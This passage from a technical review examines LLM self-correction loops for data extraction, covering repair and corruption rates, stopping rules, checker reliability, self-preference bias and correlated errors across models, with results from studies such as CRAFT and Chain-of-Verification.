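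Voting may help more on long documents than it did on product titles. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran seven models five times each on 18 research articles. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs and 4.4% were wrong in all five. The other 19.2% switched between right and wrong, and a vote across runs could correct only these. The three leading models, including GPT-5.5, were right in every run for only 87.7% of values. No one appears to have repeated Brinkmann and Bizer's full comparison on long documents with a current model, so it is unclear whether self-correction would fix more of these unstable values than a vote at the same cost.

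## Repeating the loop and deciding when to stop

One round of self-correction repairs some values and corrupts others, and on product titles the repairs and new errors nearly cancelled out. Many systems still run several rounds because later ones may repair errors the first one missed. These loops need rules for when to stop and which version of the record to return.

### Where repeated rounds lead

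Let *c* be the repair rate for one round and *k* the corruption rate. If accuracy is *a* before a round, then:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Accuracy stops moving when repairs and corruptions are equal, which happens at:

limit = *c* / (*c* + *k*)

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by 1 − *c* − *k*, so after *t* rounds:

accuracy = limit − (1 − *c* − *k*)^*t* × (limit − starting accuracy)

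The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. The revision in the earlier example, with rates of 20% and 5%, has a limit of 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The table follows the two extractors from that example through further rounds, with accuracy in percent:

| Extractor | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
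| Weak | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| Strong | 95.0 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

The same loop eventually raises the weak extractor's accuracy by almost 10 points and lowers the strong one's by more than 14. The limit is also the break-even point for a single round, so if the first round lowers accuracy, further rounds at the same rates will lower it more.

Records can keep changing even when the accuracy score stays the same. At 80% accuracy, another round on 1,000 fields would correct 40 of the 200 wrong values and corrupt 40 of the 800 right ones, so 80 values would change while accuracy stayed at 80%.

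Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates over one round for 29 open-weight models. Two of the results happen to share a repair rate:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Corruption rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy before | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy after | 43.0% | 88.2% |
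| Calculated limit | 65% | 87% |

The smaller model was much more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, yet it gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger model lost 1.1 points. The limits in the last row are extrapolations that assume both rates stay the same in later rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its final accuracy was always about the same. The tasks were mostly question answering, mathematics and coding, and none was extraction from documents.

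### Why the rates change

Yang and colleagues assume constant rates because each round gives the model only its latest answer, so its input does not show whether the round is the first or the fifth. This assumption is reasonable for a single question, but less so for a set of documents, which contains both easy and hard errors.

Suppose an extractor gets 300 fields wrong. Each round has a 40% chance of finding the right value for half of them and no chance for the other half. The first round repairs 60 fields, or 20%. The second repairs 36 of the remaining 240, or 15%, and the third about 22 of the remaining 204, or 11%. The repair rate falls because more and more of the remaining errors are ones the model can't fix, even though its chance of correcting each fixable error stays at 40%.

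Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, but their loop revised every answer in every round. Most extraction loops leave a value alone once the checker accepts it, so later rounds contain only values the checker has rejected. Any correct values among them are the ones it tends to misjudge.

*FormalRx* (2026) reports this problem in a loop that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker's precision dropped after the first round because few of the remaining translations were right. Over three rounds, the loop gained 4, 6 and 3 correct translations and lost 2 each time. *FormalRx* attributes the losses to the checker sending correct translations back for revision. With a different checker, the first round gained no correct translations and lost 5. The counts are small, but they show how much the result can depend on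 the checker.

### CRAFT's results by round

*CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most detailed round-by-round results for a clinical extraction loop. It used 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination from a US government database. The model is given each report and a list of its symptoms, and has to sort the symptoms into groups, from earliest to latest. Because the list is given, the test measures how a loop behaves, not whether it removes fabricated values.

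GPT-4o mini drafted the reference answers. Two annotators then reviewed them and corrected about a tenth of those used in the test. Starting from these drafts may slightly favour models that group symptoms the way GPT-4o mini does.

In the main version, CRAFT-Full, a checker prompt scores each timeline from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these criteria:

- The JSON is valid and its groups run from earliest to latest.
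- Symptoms that the report doesn't mention are in the last group.
- Every symptom appears exactly once.
- Symptoms in the same group occurred at about the same time.
- The order of the groups follows the time cues in the report.

The loop accepts a timeline that scores 3 or more. Otherwise, the extractor writes a new timeline using the full instructions, its previous attempt and the checker's feedback. After four rounds, the program returns the last timeline, whatever its score.

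The table shows the percentage of timelines that matched the reference exactly, first for a single pass without a checker, then with the loop capped at one to four rounds:

| Model | No checker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average rounds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 34.9 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 37.4 | 37.1 | 3.5 |
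| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.7 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

GPT-4.1 gained 8.7 points over four rounds, nearly all of it in the second. He et al. take this as evidence that the checker's feedback works. But with a different extraction prompt, used in another version of their system, GPT-4.1 scored 34.9% on its first attempt. One call with that prompt therefore came within a point of the full loop, which used about six calls per report.

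Llama and MedGemma gained more than six points between the first two columns, before the extractor had received any feedback. This gain probably came from a small program that tidies the JSON during the checking step. If so, removing the checker also removed the format repair, and most of the apparent benefit of checking came from that program. Feedback then added 0.6 points for Llama and 0.2 for MedGemma.

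Claude scored 37.1% with the loop and 37.8% without it. He et al. conclude that the checker made Claude revise timelines that were already nearly right. They may be right, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show it, because Claude's single pass and first round differ by 1.3 points even though both use the same prompt with no feedback. A safer conclusion is that about seven calls per report did no better than one.

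The same caution applies to CRAFT-Full's lead over PIVOT, a version with the same extractor but a different checker. The lead is 1.0 point for GPT-4.1 and smaller for the other models. But for GPT-4.1, the two versions' first rounds differ by 2.8 points, even though they should be nearly identical.

### Rewriting the whole record or editing part of it

Editing only the faulty part of a record seems safer than rewriting all of it, since the correct parts should stay unchanged. He et al. tested this with an extractor that drafts a timeline in the first round and then receives a short editing prompt with its last attempt and the feedback. They paired the extractor with the five-point rubric and, in a version called GUIDE, with a checker that uses the vaccination date as its main reference point and deducts points for clear errors.

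| Model | Checker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | rubric | 34.9 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | date-based | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | rubric | 40.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | date-based | 40.4 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | rubric | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | date-based | 26.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
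| MedGemma-27B | rubric | 20.2 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | date-based | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

Local edits helped in almost no cases. The best result in the study, Claude's 40.4%, came from a first attempt, before any revision. By the fourth round, that version had about 150 fewer correct timelines than it started with.

With the rubric, full rewriting ended 1.1 to 4.5 points ahead of local editing for all four models. This may be because the full prompt repeats the task definition every time, which gives the model some basis for rejecting bad feedback, while the editing prompt mostly specifies what to change. But local editing also started from a better first draft for GPT-4.1 and Claude, so it had more correct timelines to lose. He and colleagues didn't test the better first prompt with full rewriting, which would have been the natural next step.

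### A checker that reverses its own orders

One of the paper's examples shows how Claude lost correct timelines with GUIDE. A parent reported that their son had chest pain and fatigue on Saturday 19 June. On Monday 21 June he went to hospital with heart inflammation and high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The correct timeline has two groups, with the chest pain and fatigue first and the heart inflammation and high troponin second.

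| Round | Claude's timeline | Correct? | Score | Checker's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two groups | yes | 2/5 | merge them |
| 2 | one group | no | 2/5 | split them |
| 3 | two groups | yes | 2/5 | merge them |
| 4 | one group | no | 2/5 | none, because the loop has ended |

Claude followed the checker's instructions each time, and the program returned a wrong timeline although Claude had produced the right one twice. He et al. say the checker required firmer date evidence than the report's "Sat 6/19" and "Monday 6/21". It therefore rejected the two groups, but it also rejected the merged version.

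Every round here turns right into wrong or wrong into right, so *c* and *k* in the formula are both 1. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by −1, so the distance never shrinks.

This was probably not an isolated case. In both of Claude's local-editing versions, accuracy fell in round 2, rose in round 3 and fell again in round 4. PIVOT shows the same zigzag, with 37.6%, 35.3%, 36.7% and 36.4%. If the rates were constant and added up to less than 1, accuracy would move steadily in one direction. We would expect a zigzag if many reports were switching back and forth. Because accuracy fell in round 4, a cap of three rounds would have scored higher than the cap of four in all three versions.

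Oscillation also occurred in Hooman and colleagues' cancer symptom extractor, where 59 of the 367 flagged claims were still switching between "yes" and "no" when the loop reached its five-round cap.

### How often the checker is right

CRAFT's results don't show how often the checker was wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, February 2026) measured this directly, though on reasoning tasks. The study tested eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense.

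In one loop, the model solves a problem in separate steps and then judges whether its answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first wrong step and starts again from the step before it. The judgment can come from a single call or a vote among nine calls. The vote can reject the answer if any of the nine judges it wrong, if most do, or only if all do.

| Rule for sending back | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
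|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one check | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| any of nine | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| most of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| all nine | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

The last column comes from the formula for the limit, where *c* is the share fixed and *k* is the share broken. The models' first answers were right about 52% of the time on average, well above every break-even point, so all four rules lowered accuracy.

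Voting changed how often the loop intervened but hardly improved its judgments. If the nine checks had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have flagged about 88% of wrong answers and left about 86% of right ones alone. The actual figures were both around 70%, almost the same as for one check. The checks must therefore have mostly made the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

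The model also judged right answers less accurately in later rounds. This is probably partly a selection effect, since a right answer reaches the third round only if the model has already rejected right answers or produced wrong ones on that problem. Whatever the cause, the decline is evidence against assuming a constant corruption rate in loops that stop working on a problem once the model accepts an answer.

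Samanta and colleagues then grouped the results by how the loop had ended:

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model approved the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but found no wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop ran out of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the damage came from the second and third endings. The remedy was to return the revised answer only if the model approved it, and the first answer otherwise. The effect was clearest for GPT-OSS-20B, whose first answers to a set of competition maths problems were 61% correct. Accuracy fell to 30% with the plain loop but was 63% with the remedy.

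The average benefit was much smaller. Across all models and tasks, the published tables show averages of roughly 52% for the first answers, 51.5% for the plain loop and 53.5% with the fallback. Solving problems in separate steps had already added 6.5 points over ordinary reasoning before any correction, so here too the first attempt mattered more than the loop.

If a reliable outside signal ensures that the loop revises only wrong answers, *k* is zero and the limit is 100%. When Samanta and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, final accuracy was 20 to 40 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Some of this gain probably came from repeated guessing. The smallest model rose from 20% to 63% on multiple-choice science questions, where each rejected answer leaves fewer options.

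### Stopping rules

The oscillating vaccine report is a useful test for stopping rules because the right answer was available in two of the four rounds. This is what each common rule would have done:

| Rule | Stops after | Returned timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 3 | never | depends on the cap |
| Output is unchanged | never | depends on the cap |
| Score is unchanged | round 2 | wrong |
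| Cap of three, return the last | round 3 | right |
| Cap of four, return the last | round 4 | wrong |
| Cap of four, return the highest score | round 4 | four-way tie, so it depends on the tie-break |
| Output matches the one from two rounds earlier | round 3 | right, if it returns that output |
| Cap of four, return the first unless one is accepted | round 4 | right |

Neither a score threshold nor a test for unchanged output would have ended this cycle, so the program needs a way to detect when an earlier output recurs. One case can't show which rule is best, and the last rule does well here only because Claude's first answer was right.

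#### Score threshold

A score threshold stops the loop at the right time only if the score reflects correctness. In CRAFT-Full, Llama's timelines passed after an average of 1.2 rounds, although 72% of the final ones were wrong. Claude's were more often right, but the loop kept revising them for an average of 3.5 rounds. Three of the rubric's five points are largely for format, so a well-formatted timeline can pass early with the wrong groups. The rubric can also be too harsh. In one of the paper's examples, a timeline that matched the reference exactly scored only 3.

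He et al. chose the threshold and the cap by testing GPT-4.1 on 100 reports. A threshold of 3 gave 43% exact matches, compared with 39% for 2 and 37% for 4, but with so few reports, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The results for different caps are harder to believe. Accuracy was 22.5% with a cap of four, 20.0% with five, 11.0% with six and 19.5% with seven. The two tests also gave different results, 43% and 22.5%, for what appears to be the same combination of settings. Anyone copying these settings should retest them on their own documents.

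#### Unchanged output

The loop can stop when a revision changes nothing, which a program can check by comparing two records without another model call. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 edit 50 scientific abstracts ten times in a row. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a round with no changes, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did, after 4.7 rounds on average. But only 56% were unchanged in the tenth round, so some had started changing again.

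The model was polishing style and had instructions to keep every number, so the experiment measures stability, not correctness. An extractor's output can also be stable but wrong, as when it writes 500 mg for a missing dose and then confirms it. For extracted records, the program should standardise the format of values before comparing them. Otherwise, a switch between "3 March 2027" and "2027-03-03" would keep the loop running even though the date is the same.

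#### Fixed cap

Most evidence favours a low cap on the number of rounds. *GIER* (2025) ran five rounds on a task that involves finding the sentences that support or refute a scientific claim. Recall of those sentences rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds and by 0.1% in the fourth, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The decisions about the claims were no more accurate after five rounds than before.

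The best maximum number of rounds varies by model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek gained almost nothing after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept correcting errors through the third. The paper attributes this to calculation mistakes, which are easy to fix on a second look and made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's.

Whether repeating the loop helps also depends on how good the first attempt is. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) matches facts to entries in a classification system. Repeated revision did better than a weak single pass. But when the first round already made several attempts in parallel, up to three more rounds brought no improvement, even though they replaced 13.8% of the candidates. Across 2,509 facts, the share with the right entry among the top 50 went from 55.0% to 54.4%, a difference that could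 be due to chance.

#### Keeping the best version

Returning the last version makes sense only if later versions are usually better. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) stores every version with an estimated error score, which combines the agreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence and a check of its reasoning steps. If a revision raises the error score by more than 0.1, the program goes back to the previous version. If an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, the program stops and returns the version with the lowest score. The program runs for at most three rounds.

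With GPT-4, the method reached 79.8% accuracy on 440 reasoning tasks, and 77.1% without the step that goes back to the previous version. Answers switched back and forth in 3.6% of tasks, compared with 11.2% for Self-Refine and 14.5% for a plain request to reconsider. Raising the cap from one round to two increased accuracy from 73.4% to 78.2%. Higher caps made less difference, with 79.8% accuracy for three rounds and 79.6% for four.

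These gains come from tasks that GPT-4 itself generated with deliberate errors, so gains on real documents may be smaller. The paper also reports that the system cut harmful revisions from 15.6% to 8.2% by reverting to earlier versions. This result is less convincing than the accuracy results, because the paper counts a revision as harmful when the system's own error score rises, not when a right answer becomes wrong.

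Choosing the best version fails when all versions get the same score, as with the vaccine report that scored 2 every time. Returning the first version avoids that problem, but in extraction the first version may contain a fabricated value that the checker correctly rejected.

A developer can use a labelled sample to decide when to stop for a particular model and task. The loop already produces a record in every round, so the developer only has to save and score each one. The table from He and colleagues shows that doing this would have led them to stop after the first round for Claude with local edits.

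## Why a model misses errors in its own extractions

A checking loop relies on the model detecting errors it has just made. In the experiments so far, models often approved wrong values and rejected right ones. A check works better when it is easier than the extraction and when the checker is unlikely to repeat the extractor's mistake.

### Is checking easier than extracting?

There are good reasons to think checking an extraction should be easier than producing it. An extractor may have to fill fifty fields from twenty pages in one pass, while a checker can answer one narrow question about one value, using a short passage. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking long tasks, adds two more reasons. Comparing several attempts exposes disagreements between them, and a targeted search of the source can find evidence that every attempt left out.

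Some problems, such as Sudoku, are also much quicker to check than to solve. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, and less with questions of specialised knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

Extraction has some of both. Searching a five-sentence note for "500" is as easy as checking a Sudoku, but there is no such shortcut for these problems:

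- Ambiguous definitions: the parties sign a contract on 3 March, it takes effect on 1 April, and the schema asks for the "contract date". A checker that sees only the field name has to choose between the same two dates as the extractor did.
- Negation and syntax: a note says, "His mother, who has diabetes, reports that he stopped his tablets." To decide who has diabetes, the checker must parse the sentence that misled the extractor.
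- Facts spread over a long document: page 3 gives a dose of 500 mg, and page 40 raises it to 850 mg. A checker that sees only page 3 will approve 500 as the current dose, and one that reads everything has as much to read as the extractor had.
- Absence: confirming that a value is missing still means reading the whole document.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a checker that reviews extracted items one by one has nothing to examine. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a similar limit. Its verifier can correct only claims that an extractor has stated in a usable form. For one property of crystals, the extractor did this in 54% of cases, so even a perfect verifier could not have caught errors in the rest.

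In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and concluded that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only in tasks that are exceptionally easy to verify. These include tasks whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. Extraction seems to be one such task, since a record splits into fields.

But splitting helps only if the separate questions are easier than the original one. The clinic's schema already has a named field for the metformin dose, so a separate question about that dose largely repeats the extraction. Splitting should help more with long lists and schemas with hundreds of fields, where the extractor had to divide its attention.

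### Shared errors

Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 items, 100 of them wrong, and a checker deletes the items it flags, never flagging a correct one. Suppose also that the checker misses 20 of the 100 errors if its mistakes are independent of the extractor's, but 80 if both misread the text in the same way.

| Share of errors that come from a common misreading | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among remaining items |
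|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| half | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| all | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |

A second check widens the gap. Another independent checker would reduce the 20 remaining errors to 4. But if 80 errors survived because the text misleads the model, the same model will probably approve most of them again. For example, Samanta and colleagues found that a majority vote of nine checks was hardly better than one check.

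Shared errors also make checkers difficult to test. A checker that catches 80 of 100 random errors inserted into correct records may still miss more than 20% of errors in real use. The model didn't make the inserted errors, so the test is weak evidence of how often it would repeat its own.

### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known attempt to stop a model repeating its mistakes is Chain-of-Verification, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model carries out four steps:

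1. Draft: it answers the user's question.
2. Plan: it reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. Verify: it answers those questions.
4. Revise: it writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which a user asks for politicians born in New York and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. When a verification question asks where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

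Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a second prompt without the draft. The factored version also gives each question its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. They hid the draft because a model tends to repeat claims that are already in its prompt, including false ones.

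They tested the method on Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023:

| Test | Measure | Draft | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several short answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | supported facts, % | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

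The factored version beat the joint one on every test, although each list test had fewer than 60 questions. The two-step version scored highest on the first test, at 0.36. For biographies, an extra step that compared each verification answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%.

On the first test, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. Although these percentages measure different things, they suggest that the model had often learned a person's birthplace but did not use it when writing the list.

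On that test, the two-step version raised precision but removed 36% of the right names along with 77% of the wrong ones. The results were better for the biographies, where the extra comparison step reduced the average number of wrong facts from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 and the number of correct ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

The wording of the questions may matter too. With the factored version, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 on the Wikipedia lists, and yes-or-no questions gave 0.19. The difference is small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Many extraction checks use yes-or-no questions.

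The model had no source documents in these tests, so every answer came from memory. For extraction, a factored check would provide the clinical note and the question "What dose of metformin is listed?", without mentioning 500 mg. For the colon cancer error, the question could be "Who had colon cancer?" A program or another model call would then compare the answers with the record. The prompt should omit only the extracted value and keep the field's definition and the surrounding text.

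### Self-correction without outside information

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their answers by reviewing them, with no outside help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at first, after one round of review and after two:

| Model | School maths problems | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
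| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Every score fell. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, but the other models answered only 200 questions from each, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues think GPT-3.5 did so badly on the commonsense questions because several of the options look relevant, and asking it to review its answer pushes it towards a different one.

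They then used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's scores rose to 84.3% and 89.7%, which suggests its main difficulty was telling right answers from wrong ones. Here too, part of the gain on multiple-choice questions may have come from repeated guessing.

Having copies of a model criticise one another did not make up for the lack of an answer key. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the maths problems over two rounds, producing nine responses, and got 83.0% right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

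Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing research published up to May 2024. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they seldom produced reliable feedback on their own work. Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks, because the apparent successes had relied on answer keys or weak first prompts. Self-correction did work with reliable outside tools or after training on large amounts of feedback.

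These conclusions predate most models that reason at length before answering. Some newer models can improve their answers without help, but only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.4 points in Stav and colleagues' tests.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't question text in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

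blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On school maths problems, 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning recovered from an error 88.1% of the time when it was in the user's message, but 18.3% of the time when it was in their own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 79% on these problems and averaged 64.5% across all three test sets.

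The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui attributes this to training data in which models often catch and correct their own mistakes.

Most extraction loops avoid the harder condition because they put the extracted record into a new prompt. The blind spot matters more when a model extracts and checks in a single reply, which could be one reason Gero and colleagues' combined prompt did worse than separate calls.

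Tsui's results for the models' own errors are more relevant to extraction. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, even when they appeared in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, corrected 89.5% of the inserted errors in school maths but only 6.4% of its own errors on another collection of maths problems. Without the two hardest sets in that collection, it corrected 12.5%.

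The problems were not the same, and a model got credit only for reaching the right final answer, so noticing an error wasn't enough. Still, we would expect a gap this large if a model can't recognise most of its own errors, wherever they appear. A fresh prompt would then help only with the few it can recognise.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found that small models judge their own solutions poorly. On a standard set of maths problems, three models with up to 7 billion parameters correctly judged whether their answers were right only 54% to 57% of the time, close to chance. Training raised this to between 77% and 87%.

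### Self-preference

Another explanation is that models favour their own answers. In earlier experiments, a model judged its own wrong answer against another model's right one, and researchers counted how often it chose its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that can't answer a question may also struggle to judge the answers, whichever model wrote them. They repeated the comparison with a third model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

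In reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The test closest to extraction used multiple-choice questions about a text. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

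Self-preference also varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found biases ranging from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. A negative bias means that a model rated its own answers lower than the other judges did.

Hiding which model extracted a value is unlikely to solve the problem, mainly because the items a model extracts wrongly also tend to be hard for it to judge.

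### Do different models make different mistakes?

If a model can't recognise its own errors, a different model might. Suppose the second model works out each value for itself and flags any disagreement. It misses an error only if it also gets the item wrong and arrives at the same wrong value, so:

missed errors = (share of the extractor's errors that the checker also gets wrong) × (share of those where both give the same wrong value)

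Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the second factor in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

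The figure is higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on the first factor. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the work of AI agents met written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the number of errors two models shared divided by the number that either made, and both made equally many, then each model shared roughly 28% to 34% of its errors with the other.

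These results are compatible because two models can seldom fail on the same item but usually give the same wrong value when they do. If the checker also fails on a third of the items the extractor got wrong, and gives the same wrong value for 60% of those, it misses 20% of the extractor's errors. If it fails on 90% of them and gives the same wrong value for 87% of those, it misses 78%. A second model could therefore be either a good check or nearly useless, though these percentages come from different tasks.

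Errors may overlap most when models rely on similar background knowledge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An extraction checker can consult the document, so it should depend less on background knowledge. But a document can also make one wrong value especially easy to mistake for the right one, as with the two contract dates.

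Lu and colleagues compared checkers by subtracting the solver's original accuracy from the accuracy of the answers each checker accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked a related model, and usually largest when it checked a model from a different family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong answers.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, perhaps because they already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a separate self-check will help less as models improve.

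Their measure doesn't penalise a checker for rejecting right answers, because the solver can try again. An extraction loop that deletes rejected values doesn't retry, so a strict checker can remove many correct values, as the BioRED critic did.

Some evidence from extraction suggests that models' errors differ enough for combining their outputs to help. *PromptPort* (2026) trained a checker to choose each field's value from the outputs of several small models, which added 14 to 16 F1 points beyond the gain from repairing formats. But the checker had learned which model was more reliable for each field, and a second model without that training would lack this information.

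### Same context, fresh context or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared all three arrangements on code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces and inserted five errors into each. The reviewers then had to find them:

| Reviewer | F1, % |
|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session, second review | 21.7 |
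| Claude, fresh session | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 |

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the review in a fresh session, and it was worse. Using a different model did not necessarily improve the review, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude's first review of its own work.

A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

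The study has serious weaknesses. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the raw output, and the scoring program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. The errors were also planted, so the results may underestimate how much better a different model is at reviewing than one that repeats its own natural mistakes.

The evidence from extraction is much more limited. In their satellite study, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus check each other's records. DeepSeek found five of Qwen's seven known errors and raised no false alarms. Qwen found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and wrongly flagged 13 correct fields. On three inputs, it flagged DeepSeek's record for omitting the 65 g abort threshold, a value Qwen had extracted by mistake.

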